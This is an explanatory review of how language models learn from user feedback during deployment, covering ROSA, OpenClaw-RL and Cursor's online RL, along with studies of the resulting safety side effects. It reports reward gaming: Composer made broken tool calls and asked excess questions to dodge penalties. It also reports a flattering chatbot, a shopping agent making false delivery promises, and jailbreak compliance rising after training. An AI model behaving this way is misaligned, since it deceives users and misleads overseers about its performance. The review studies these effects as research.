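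A better test of stability updated Qwen3-0.6B ten times on problems it never solved, then tested it on other material. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 51.0% to 51.4%, and its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. A user who changed the subject mid-conversation would probably not notice any damage to these abilities.

Each update adds a delay, so at first ROSA sometimes solved fewer problems than the baseline in the same time. It then overtook the baseline because it needed fewer turns. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took about 1.8 times as long as the baseline per problem, and peak memory rose by at most one gigabyte.

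### Learning, or crossing off wrong answers?

Being told accurately whether each answer is right helps even a system that learns nothing. On the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, someone who guessed blindly but never repeated a rejected option would solve every question by the fourth turn. With repeats allowed, ten blind guesses would solve 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Qwen3-8B solved 41% in ten turns without ROSA and 75% with it, so ROSA nearly doubled the score but left it below what blind guessing would achieve.

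A baseline this far below chance must be repeating itself or failing to give an answer, and both seem to happen. Qwen3-0.6B solved only 12% of the same questions in ten turns, and 9% with ROSA and the answer key, when a single blind guess per question would get 25%. Most of its responses must have contained no answer that the program could read.

The baseline scores on MATH were probably also low because a length limit cut responses off, as in the original TTRL experiments. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 5% of the problems in ten attempts, yet Zuo and colleagues measured 52% for this model on the much harder AIME 2024, with single responses and before any TTRL. Qwen3-8B's baseline on MATH-500 was 59% with ten attempts, while Zuo and colleagues measured 82% with one.

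The paper's case study fits this explanation. The model has to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, and it reaches the right answer, (3, π/2), in the first turn both with and without ROSA, so it has no mathematical mistake to correct. The checker still rejects the response, apparently because it breaks off before stating the answer in the required form. The baseline then goes over the problem again and concludes that it was right, while the model with ROSA writes a final-answer section in the third turn. Penalising the words of a rambling response may be enough to make the next one shorter, and even ROSA's very limited updates could do that.

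A fairer baseline would give the model up to ten separate attempts and stop at the first one that matches the answer key. The model would be less likely to repeat its failures because they would not be in the prompt. Wei and colleagues come close to this in a comparison on Qwen3-0.6B that limited every method to ten turns or samples.

| Method | MATH problems solved (%) | Time relative to baseline |
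|---|---|---|
| Ten-turn conversation | 26.0 | 1 |
| Best of ten samples | 36.4 | 10 |
| Reflexion (the model writes a critique of its errors) | 39.2 | 2.1 |
| TTRL | 45.4 | 21.3 |
| ROSA | 50.2 | 1.8 |

Separate samples beat the conversation by ten points, so the conversation seems to have hurt the model's performance. ROSA scored 14 points higher than the separate samples. This lead is good evidence that the updates help if the best sample was chosen using the answer key. Otherwise, ROSA had the advantage of being told which answers were wrong. TTRL lacked that advantage, since it learns only from votes.

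A simpler control would block any final answer the user has already rejected and sample again. It needs no training, and ROSA's gain over it would better measure what the model learned from rejection.

More detailed feedback helped. Qwen3-0.6B reached 60.4% on MATH when GPT-5.2 judged each step of the reasoning and ROSA penalised only the faulty step. It reached 52.2% when a judge gave only an overall score, barely more than the 50.2% from answer-key feedback. Part of the gain from step-by-step feedback presumably comes from GPT-5.2's mathematical ability, which few users could match.

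### Changing the words and the weights together

ROSA reduces a complaint to one number, −1. If someone asks for a shorter email, this lowers the probability of the whole email, including the parts that were fine. The complaint stays in the prompt, but it may be vague. *Words & Weights* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ROSA2, which combines ROSA with a system that rewrites the complaint.

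After a failed attempt, ROSA2 does two things in parallel:

1. It examines the failed response and rewrites the user's message as a specific instruction for the next turn. If the user gave no explanation, it writes an instruction from scratch.
2. It updates an adapter with ROSA's method, using the same failed response and its reward.

The first part uses TextGrad, an existing method where a language model critiques an output and then revises the prompt based on that critique. Its developers call the critique a textual gradient, although the method doesn't calculate a derivative. From the second turn on, each failed response was an attempt to follow a rewritten instruction, so the weight updates are meant to correct failures of ability instead of misunderstandings.

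The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, and MT-AIME24 consists of AIME problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Words only (TextGrad) | Weights only (ROSA) | Both (ROSA2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.0 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 84.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 24.2 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
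| MT-AIME24 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
| HumanEval | 78.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 88.4 |

On MATH, rewriting the prompt with TextGrad worked as well as changing the model's weights with ROSA. Across five models and seven benchmarks, ROSA beat TextGrad in 24 of 35 comparisons, but 14 of those wins were by less than two points. These results weaken the case for ROSA alone, because prompt rewriting makes no changes to the model that would need to be undone.

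ROSA2 had the best score in all 35. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, the gain from both together (31 points) was larger than the two separate gains combined (26). Other models benefited less. Qwen3-0.6B scored 65.0 with TextGrad, 66.2 with ROSA and 70.8 with ROSA2. (On SuperGPQA, the two smallest models have identical scores under all four methods, which looks like a copying error.)

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B use only one method for five turns and then switch to the other. Progress had slowed by then, but it picked up after the switch, whichever method came first. They conclude that each method overcomes failures the other can't. That is reasonable, but changing methods may also help just by breaking a run of similar answers.

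The paper supports the combination with a theorem that a better prompt always reduces the size of the weight update the model needs. However, in the formula for a single response, the size of ROSA's update depends on the probability and gradient of the rejected response, not directly on how far the model is from what the user wants, so the theorem must rest on further assumptions. The updates did get smaller in the paper's measurements on MATH.

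The clearest case for changing weights comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the seven-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS completed 13.2% without adaptation, 13.7% with TextGrad (better instructions only), 17.8% with ROSA (weight updates only) and 23.6% with ROSA2 (both). Better instructions alone hardly helped, perhaps because the agent's difficulty was carrying out precise actions. Much of the benefit of the weight updates appeared only when they were combined with better instructions.

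ROSA2 also shortened the conversations. Qwen3-8B needed an average of 4.4 turns to solve a MATH problem, compared with 7.2 for the baseline and 6.3 for ROSA. (The paper reports a 40% reduction compared with ROSA, but the reduction is 30% compared with ROSA and roughly 40% compared with the baseline.) The average time per problem fell less, from 335 seconds to 298, which is still longer than most people would wait for a corrected answer to a school mathematics problem. Dividing time by turns suggests that each turn took longer, at about 68 seconds instead of 46, although the two averages may cover different sets of problems.

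Wei and colleagues also found that, even with better feedback, progress stopped on problems that needed mathematical concepts the model barely knew in the language of the question, and on programming tasks that used obscure software libraries. They recommend looking up such information instead.

### Simulated users and real ones

Neither paper reports a test with live users. A caption in the ROSA paper mentions interaction with humans, but the text describes "human-like prompts" that follow each incorrect attempt. In both papers' main benchmarks, software judges the model's answers using the correct answer or tests of the model's code, whereas a user who asks a difficult question may not be able to judge the answer as reliably.

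Wei and colleagues tested ROSA with noisy feedback by varying how the messages were worded, but they did not vary whether the verdicts were correct. The test therefore shows little about how ROSA handles users who are wrong. If a user mistakenly rejects a correct answer, ROSA suppresses it, and if a user mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, the exchange ends.

Learning preferences is a more natural use for the method, because the user is the authority on them. Wei and colleagues tested this with ALOE, a benchmark of simulated people with different personalities and interests. Qwen3-8B had a ten-turn conversation with each of 100 personas without seeing their descriptions. GPT-5.6 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the persona, and ROSA converted the ratings into rewards between −1 and +1. This time the model learned from good replies as well as bad ones, and the system reset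 it before each new persona.

| Turn | Baseline | ROSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 4.99 |

ROSA adapted much faster, but by the tenth turn the baseline had nearly caught up just by reading the conversation. Changing the weights therefore mostly helped the model adapt a few turns sooner, which is still useful in a short conversation.

GPT-5.6 supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the average of 4.99 out of 5 may mean that the model learned what each persona liked or what GPT-5.6 rates highly, such as agreeing with the persona. Ratings from people who hadn't supplied the rewards could help distinguish these explanations. Wei and colleagues compared a different GPT-5.6 scoring scheme with five human annotators, who gave almost the same ratings, but the annotators were grading 50 solutions to mathematics problems.

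## Can a model in service learn from the reactions of its users?

ROSA discards what it has learned from a user when the conversation ends. OpenClaw-RL, released in March 2026, keeps its updates, so one user's complaint can change the answers that they or other users get later. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built it around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can work with the files there.

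### Following one reply

Suppose a student asks OpenClaw to explain a homework problem and gets a bulleted list with bold headings and a boxed answer. The student replies, "Can you write that in normal sentences?" Nobody has pressed a rating button, but the reply shows that the answer missed the mark. Whatever follows an agent's action is a next-state signal. It can be a user's reply, the output of a tool or an error message. This reply goes through five steps:

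1. OpenClaw sends it to the server that runs the model. The server uses a session label to match it with the answer that prompted it, and ignores background requests such as tidying the assistant's memory.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and the reply and votes +1, −1 or 0. The system can take several votes and use the majority. The judge's instructions count thanks or moving on as +1, a request to redo or change something as −1, and an ambiguous reply as 0. The student's request earns −1.
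3. The judge decides whether the reply also contains a useful correction. This one does, so the judge turns it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Explain the solution in plain sentences, without lists or bold text." In the experiments, the system generated three candidate hints.
4. The answer, the score and the hints go into a buffer. Once it holds 16 samples, the trainer updates the weights.
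5. The trainer passes the new weights to the server at a fixed changeover point, so users don't get a mixture of two versions.

Answering, judging and training run separately, so nobody waits for an update, but this requires a lot of hardware. Even with a model of only four billion parameters, the main experiments used eight GPUs: four for training, two for answering and two for judging.

### Why use both a score and a hint?

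Almost every reply yields a score, but a score of +1 or −1 carries at most one bit of information. As with ROSA, the student's −1 also penalizes the whole answer, including any correct arithmetic. Because a real request gets only one answer, GRPO has no group to compare it with, so the advantage is the score itself, and a neutral 0 gives no training signal.

Hints are far more detailed but rarer, because a reply like "thanks, looks good" contains no correction. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate its probabilities for the answer it already wrote. The model with the hint then serves as a teacher for the model without it, as in TTPO's self-distillation. The trainer compares the four most likely tokens at each position, so a 300-token answer yields 1,200 comparisons.

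The combined loss at each position, which training tries to lower, is

L = ℓ(r, ρ(y)) + Σᵥ ℓ(A(v), ρ(v))

where ℓ(A, ρ) = max(−A · ρ, −A · clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28))

The first term uses the score r and the token y that the model actually wrote. The second adds up the four likeliest tokens v and disappears if there is no hint. ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and ℓ is GRPO's usual clipped objective. The two terms have equal weight by default. The advantage of each token in the second term is

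A(v) = w(v) · clip(log π_hint(v) − log π_old(v), −1, +1)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the answer, π_hint is the same model with the hint in its prompt, and w(v) is the old probability of v, rescaled so that the four weights add up to 1.

Suppose the four most likely first tokens of the model's answer are a bold marker at 50%, "The" at 30%, and two others at 10% and 5%. With the hint, the bold marker falls to 2% and "The" rises to 60%. The bold marker's log ratio is −3.22, which is clipped to −1 and multiplied by its weight of 0.53 to give an advantage of −0.53. The advantage for "The" is about +0.22. Without clipping, the bold marker's advantage would have been −1.69, and a few tokens like this could dominate an update.

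In a test where the model used tools to solve mathematics problems, its answers kept getting longer. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping.

The choice of hint also matters because a vague or misleading one tends to pull the teacher towards tokens the model would hardly ever write, which makes training unstable. For each candidate hint, the system counts how many of the model's four most likely tokens at each position remain in the top four when the hint is added to the prompt. It adds up these counts over the whole answer and uses the hint with the highest total. A weakness of this rule is that a hint that changed nothing would get a perfect total. The rule favours small corrections and could pass over a good hint that called for a completely different answer.

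Still, choosing hints this way helped in practice. With a 32-billion-parameter model, simulated users got what they wanted after an average of 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 when the system chose hints at random and 15.8 when it trained on scores alone. Random hints were therefore no better than training without hints.

### Ten sessions with three simulated users

The main experiment had three users, played by another language model, Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases like "well done!". (The instructions in the paper's appendix describe a different student, who wants to understand the method and doesn't ask to hide the AI's help.) The first message of each session never mentioned these preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how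 many sessions passed before the model's first reply met the user's preferences in three consecutive sessions.

They compared the method with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which add stored information about the user to later prompts. The table gives the average number of sessions over five trials, where lower is better.

| Method | Three users share a model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
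| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints clearly work better together. The advantage of training over memory is less convincing, because it exists only when the three users share a model. With separate models the averages are practically equal, and learning the student's preference took 19.2 sessions with training but 13.4 with Mem0. Memory is also easier to undo, although it makes every later prompt longer.

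Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helps because the three preferences are connected. A simpler explanation is that a shared model learns from three times as many sessions. After about ten sessions per user, the shared model has learned from about 31 in total, whereas a separate model needed 15. The users also had different jobs, so the model could tell from the request which style to use. Two students with opposite tastes would have been a harder test and a more realistic one for a service with many users.

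The preferences were also easy to detect. A program can count 100 tokens or look for "well done!", and the measure doesn't take into account whether the homework was right. Above all, the simulated users had instructions to ask for a rewrite whenever they were dissatisfied, which real people often don't bother to do.

The system can also learn from next states that involve no user. Wang and colleagues added a score for each step to the usual reward for completing a task. The result rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a computer screen, although they tested the second agent on its training tasks.

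### What Cursor learned from programmers

The best public evidence from real users comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

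In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward in actual use also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

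The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of opportunities. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the new model would have cut rejected suggestions by about 30%. The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a real improvement for programmers tired of bad ones.

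The task of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder because it edits files and runs commands over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights, but it doesn't fully specify the reward. In a live comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

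Jackson and colleagues report that they at first discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. This can happen even though training never rewards a broken call. If the valid attempts at a hard task keep failing, each update lowers their probability and raises that of other outputs, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

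The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Tab learned useful restraint from a reward that also gives 0 for doing nothing, but too much restraint is a failure in an agent that people have asked to write code.

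Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will notice. The argument has some merit, and simulated environments are open to exploitation too. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks there. But users don't always complain in a way that the reward can register. A clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who gets it, and Cursor learned through monitoring that the model was asking too many.

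The account may no longer describe the current product. In November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer under "Models".

Few other companies have published live results, but *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day test of a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results. Sales conversions rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another, although the first gain only just reached statistical significance. A completed sale is much harder to misread than a chat message, so the test is weak evidence about learning from conversation.

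### Does the model learn during each interaction?

Unlike ROSA, which updates its weights while a user waits for the next answer, these systems collect signals during each interaction and learn from them later, in batches. OpenClaw-RL needs 16 samples for an update, so someone whose conversations yield ten samples a day would trigger an update about every day and a half. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather the data for the next step. It could release a new version of Composer about every five hours, after testing for serious regressions.

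Large batches are necessary because individual reactions are noisy. But they take time to collect, and a policy-gradient step assumes that the current policy wrote the responses it learns from. If users are reacting to an older version of the model, the update may correct behavior that the model no longer shows, or push a change past the point where it helps. Cursor releases new versions frequently to keep the data fresh. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that takes in accept and reject decisions and sends back new weights.

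The delay may grow as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users typically reacted within an hour of an edit. If an agent works alone for most of a day, there will be fewer reactions, and each will arrive long after the decisions that caused it. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because the user can judge a finished result. But it will be harder to work out which of several hundred steps made the result good or bad.

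### One heart in a thousand messages

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply as feedback for its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. These few hearts came mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye.

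A reward model learned to predict whether a reply would get a heart from a user, using a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. It was then used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. This training was a single run of one to two days rather than a continuous loop. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest heart reward got 28% more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

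The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 7% of the extra hearts, so most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

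Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Hearts are therefore a plausible measure of satisfaction among people who give them, but not among people who, for example, get a correct answer to a tax question and leave without reacting. Training on hearts makes the chatbot more cheerful with everyone because the people who give hearts like cheerfulness, and cheerfulness can become flattery.

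*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people learn what a model does badly and avoid those requests. A model can't learn from requests it never gets, and a live test may miss an improvement on those tasks until people try them again.

### Thanks, silence and follow-up questions

A reward based on users' reactions also depends on reading them correctly, which politeness makes difficult. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested this with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that worked for simulated users by day and trained every night. The method was simpler than OpenClaw-RL's. A separate, frozen model read the users' reactions, and the system fine-tuned the working model on attempts that seemed to please them and on pairs of better and worse attempts.

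In an online shop, the starting model scored about 13 out of 100. Training on the true outcomes raised this to about 62 within a week. When the training examples were instead chosen by a reader that couldn't recognise failure if the customer was polite, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three runs, the model had learned from one to three customers who warmly thanked it for trying and left without buying anything.

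Kongsilp then built a reader that first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs now stood at 53 to 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, and these runs got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had sunk to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Nobody yet knows why. (Letting the working model interpret the reactions itself was no solution. In a year-long test, its average score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.)

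OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to count it as success when a user says thanks or moves on, but Kongsilp's stricter reader learned to ignore these same reactions. The simulated users in OpenClaw-RL's experiment always asked for what they wanted, so the experiment could not expose this weakness.

Silence is even harder to learn from, because it contains nothing to interpret. Meta's reward model treats a missing heart as a negative example, Kongsilp's system learns nothing from silence, and a shopping-agent study from August 2026 includes a case where silence means rejection. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and users leave without responding after 60% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones. Then about three quarters of silences follow a good answer, so a system that treats silence as rejection is usually wrong.

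*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It trained a model using a reward for ranking the purchased product highly, combined with hints from users' follow-up messages. The model put the purchased product first in 42% of test cases, up from 27%. This is a large gain, but it was measured on old logs, with no live test, so it doesn't show that customers would buy more or be happier.

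One of its examples is also worrying. A customer wanted clothes delivered the same day, and the original agent offered items marked for next-day delivery. The customer neither replied nor bought anything. After training, the model recommended several of the same brands and promised same-day delivery, and the judge marked the problem as solved. If the delivery dates hadn't changed, the model had learned to make a false promise, which the customer would discover only after paying.

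A follow-up message isn't necessarily a complaint either, since it may simply continue the task, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes. "Now make it shorter" could be a correction or the next planned step. Even a real correction may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to sort negative feedback from real chats, and the model judged that only 48% of it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan reasonably wants a new answer, but the next person may want meat. If a shared model learns from both kinds of feedback, about half its corrections will reflect the preferences of individual users.

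Corrections are still valuable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a large model fixed 89% of the problems in real chats when it saw the user's feedback, and 70% when it tried to improve the answer without it. A smaller model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. Yet when the large model fixed a problem only with feedback, a model judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time. The figures for real chats are rough, because people often disagreed with the program that decided whether a problem was fixed. But the judge also did poorly on errors that the researchers had planted. When the large model corrected one of these only with feedback, the judge chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. A developer who relies on model judges could therefore discard some of the most useful feedback.

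Even an attentive user can't see some failures. In a second set of experiments, Kongsilp's models served simulated airline and retail customers, who couldn't see whether the booking or order in the database had really changed. The customers thanked the agent sincerely, the reader correctly recognised the thanks as approval, and 80% of the resulting lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, and with three runs each, the difference between the two could be chance. The wrong lessons arose because customers mistakenly believed that their requests, such as cancelling a flight, had been carried out, so reading their messages more accurately couldn't have revealed the failures.

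## What happens to refusals and honesty when the weights keep changing?

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and to tell users things they may not want to hear. Test-time rewards rarely measure either behaviour. A reward based on a vote on a mathematics problem depends only on the answer, and one based on customer satisfaction can be high even when the booking the customer was promised doesn't exist. But the same weights produce the solutions, the refusals and the honest answers, so training on one can change the others.

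### Refusals under majority voting

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect for TTRL in five small instruction-trained models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained an adapter for each model on AMC problems, with 64 votes per question and no KL penalty. Before and after training, they gave the models harmful requests from three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the responses. A model's harmful compliance is the percentage of requests that drew a harmful response.

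After training on mathematics alone, harmful compliance changed by three points or less in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the other two it fell, by six points for the smallest Qwen model and from 35% to 5% for the three-billion-parameter Llama.

Deployed models receive more than maths problems, so Khattar and colleagues next mixed other prompts into the training set, about six for every ten AMC problems. The table shows harmful compliance, in per cent, before and after training. For the first three columns, they added jailbreaks from the named collection and tested the model on other prompts from it. For the last column, they added ordinary instructions and tested the model on JailbreakV-28k.

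| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

Training on harmful prompts usually made the models refuse more. The clear exception is Qwen-1.5B, whose compliance with the Llama artifacts rose from 82% to 94%. Training on ordinary instructions raised harmful compliance in all five models.

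### Why the vote usually favoured refusing

TTRL's reward does not depend on whether a response is harmful. Khattar and colleagues argue that the vote strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, whether that is refusing or complying. The same sharpening locks in an answer to a mathematics problem.

The argument is consistent with the rise to 94% but not with two other results in the same column. Llama-8B also complied with most of the Llama artifacts at the start, but its compliance rate fell slightly, from 90% to 88%. Qwen-0.5B's rate fell from 74% to zero.

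The difference probably comes from how the program extracts answers. For these prompts, it took the end of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrase, while the endings of harmful responses vary. Suppose that 40 of 64 responses comply, each with a different ending, and the other 24 refuse with the same apology. The apology gets 24 votes and every other ending gets one, so refusal wins even though most responses complied. If all 64 responses go into the update, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful response gets −0.77.

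So the vote favours the most uniform response, which may not be the most common behaviour. That helped here only by accident. A program that grouped responses by meaning would have counted 40 votes for complying.

The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The paper gives Qwen-1.5B's starting compliance with the Llama artifacts as 76%, 78% and 82% in different places, and Llama-1B's as 0% and 18%. Different test samples may explain these discrepancies, but a change of a few points in the table is still weak evidence of a real effect.

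### Ordinary instructions and lost mathematics

The result for ordinary instructions matters most for a live service, because most of its requests are of this kind. Qi and colleagues found earlier that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were rewarded for following instructions and then followed harmful ones too. But GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. If all 64 responses to a harmless request try to help, none gains an advantage by complying, and the vote distinguishes them only by how they end. The rise in harmful compliance must therefore come indirectly, through the shared weights, and the experiment doesn't show how.

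The models also learned less mathematics from the mixtures. Llama-3B improved from 22.0% to 31.5% on AMC when it trained on AMC alone. It finished between 18.1% and 21.7% with harmful prompts in the mixture and at 16.9% with ordinary instructions, all below its starting score. The Qwen models kept at least part of their gains. The mixed runs were longer to make up for the smaller share of mathematics, but the models still saw each problem about an eighth fewer times, a difference too small to explain losses of ten points or more.

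A better explanation seems to be the collapse that Ding modelled, in which a bias shared by many questions overwhelms their separate answers. In the training logs, Llama-1B often wrote that a question was "a classic problem" with the answer 0, whatever the question, and Llama-8B began many solutions with nearly identical words.

Khattar and colleagues also found that inputs designed to increase harmful compliance could do so. A simple filter on the rewards worked in one test with ordinary jailbreaks, but it did not stop these inputs.

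These are the only experiments here that measure refusals under TTRL itself. They show that training repeatedly on a small set of prompts can make small models refuse more or less often. A large commercial model refuses more consistently, so refusal should win more votes, but this protects the model only on prompts where the vote can count refusal as an answer. The rise after ordinary instructions could still happen.

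### Praise that weakens refusals

OpenClaw-RL partly trains a model to match what it would have written with a hint in its prompt. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this kind of self-distillation many times, replacing the hint in each step with a short cue that contained nothing harmful. The updated model then became the teacher for the next step. They started with 20 harmful prompts, all of which Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B refused or answered safely.

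One cue was the word "Excellent". The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. When the models wrote their responses with the cue in view, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to 97% and Phi-4's from 26% to 94%. When they wrote them without the cue, as OpenClaw-RL's models do, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. An instruction not to help, used as a control, did not cause the problem.

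They then replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user instructed to accept refusals and give generally positive feedback. This user praised the first refusals, yet Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of a response, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that each round builds on the last. For example, if a compliant opening starts with odds of 1 to 99, the cue multiplies those odds by 1.2, and each round copies the change completely, the model would be as likely to comply as to refuse after about 25 rounds. The researchers measured the largest changes at the start of responses, but they describe the explanation as a hypothesis.

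Several choices make the results look worse than those of a typical run. The researchers picked the training stage with the highest harmfulness scores, excluding models that had begun to write nonsense, and trained repeatedly on a handful of harmful prompts. Random harmless prompts did not cause the effect, but harmless prompts selected with a gradient-based search did. These raised compliance to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4, even when the models wrote their responses without the cue.

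The effect also grew with model size. Across six Qwen3 models, the smallest became slightly safer, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose by 64 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that larger models respond more strongly to what is in the prompt, so the cue changes their behavior more. This is a reason not to assume that larger models are safer, although 32 billion parameters is still small by commercial standards.

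OpenClaw-RL has some protection against this failure, because plain praise should produce a score but no hint. The protection depends on the judge distinguishing praise from correction.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results when they used a similar method on 14,000 logged conversations with real people, with each user's next message as the added text. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores, for example from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions precisely. Three other models mostly improved or stayed level.

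The two results are compatible because the five scores cover helpfulness, instruction-following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge, and a model could improve on all of them while refusing less. The conversations came from a fixed archive of replies written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users never reacted to the model being trained, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model's changes alter the feedback it gets next.

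### Agents that practise until they stop refusing

Agents can also become less cautious by practising tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after training on tasks or data they had generated themselves. One group generated coding problems and learned from trying to solve them. All of the models became less safe, and when the researchers repeated the coding method for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

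The clearest example was an agent that operates a computer. It refused explicitly harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Its training had concentrated on tasks it had failed, where improving means getting further on the next attempt.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and found that the agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience, particularly experience that emphasised carrying out tasks.

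Most of this evidence comes from ordinary training followed by a safety test, with no users involved. Many of the coding models also started from base versions, which lack a finished chatbot's safety training. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks became less safe too, so the problem isn't limited to very small models or to models never trained to refuse.

### Learning to please simulated users

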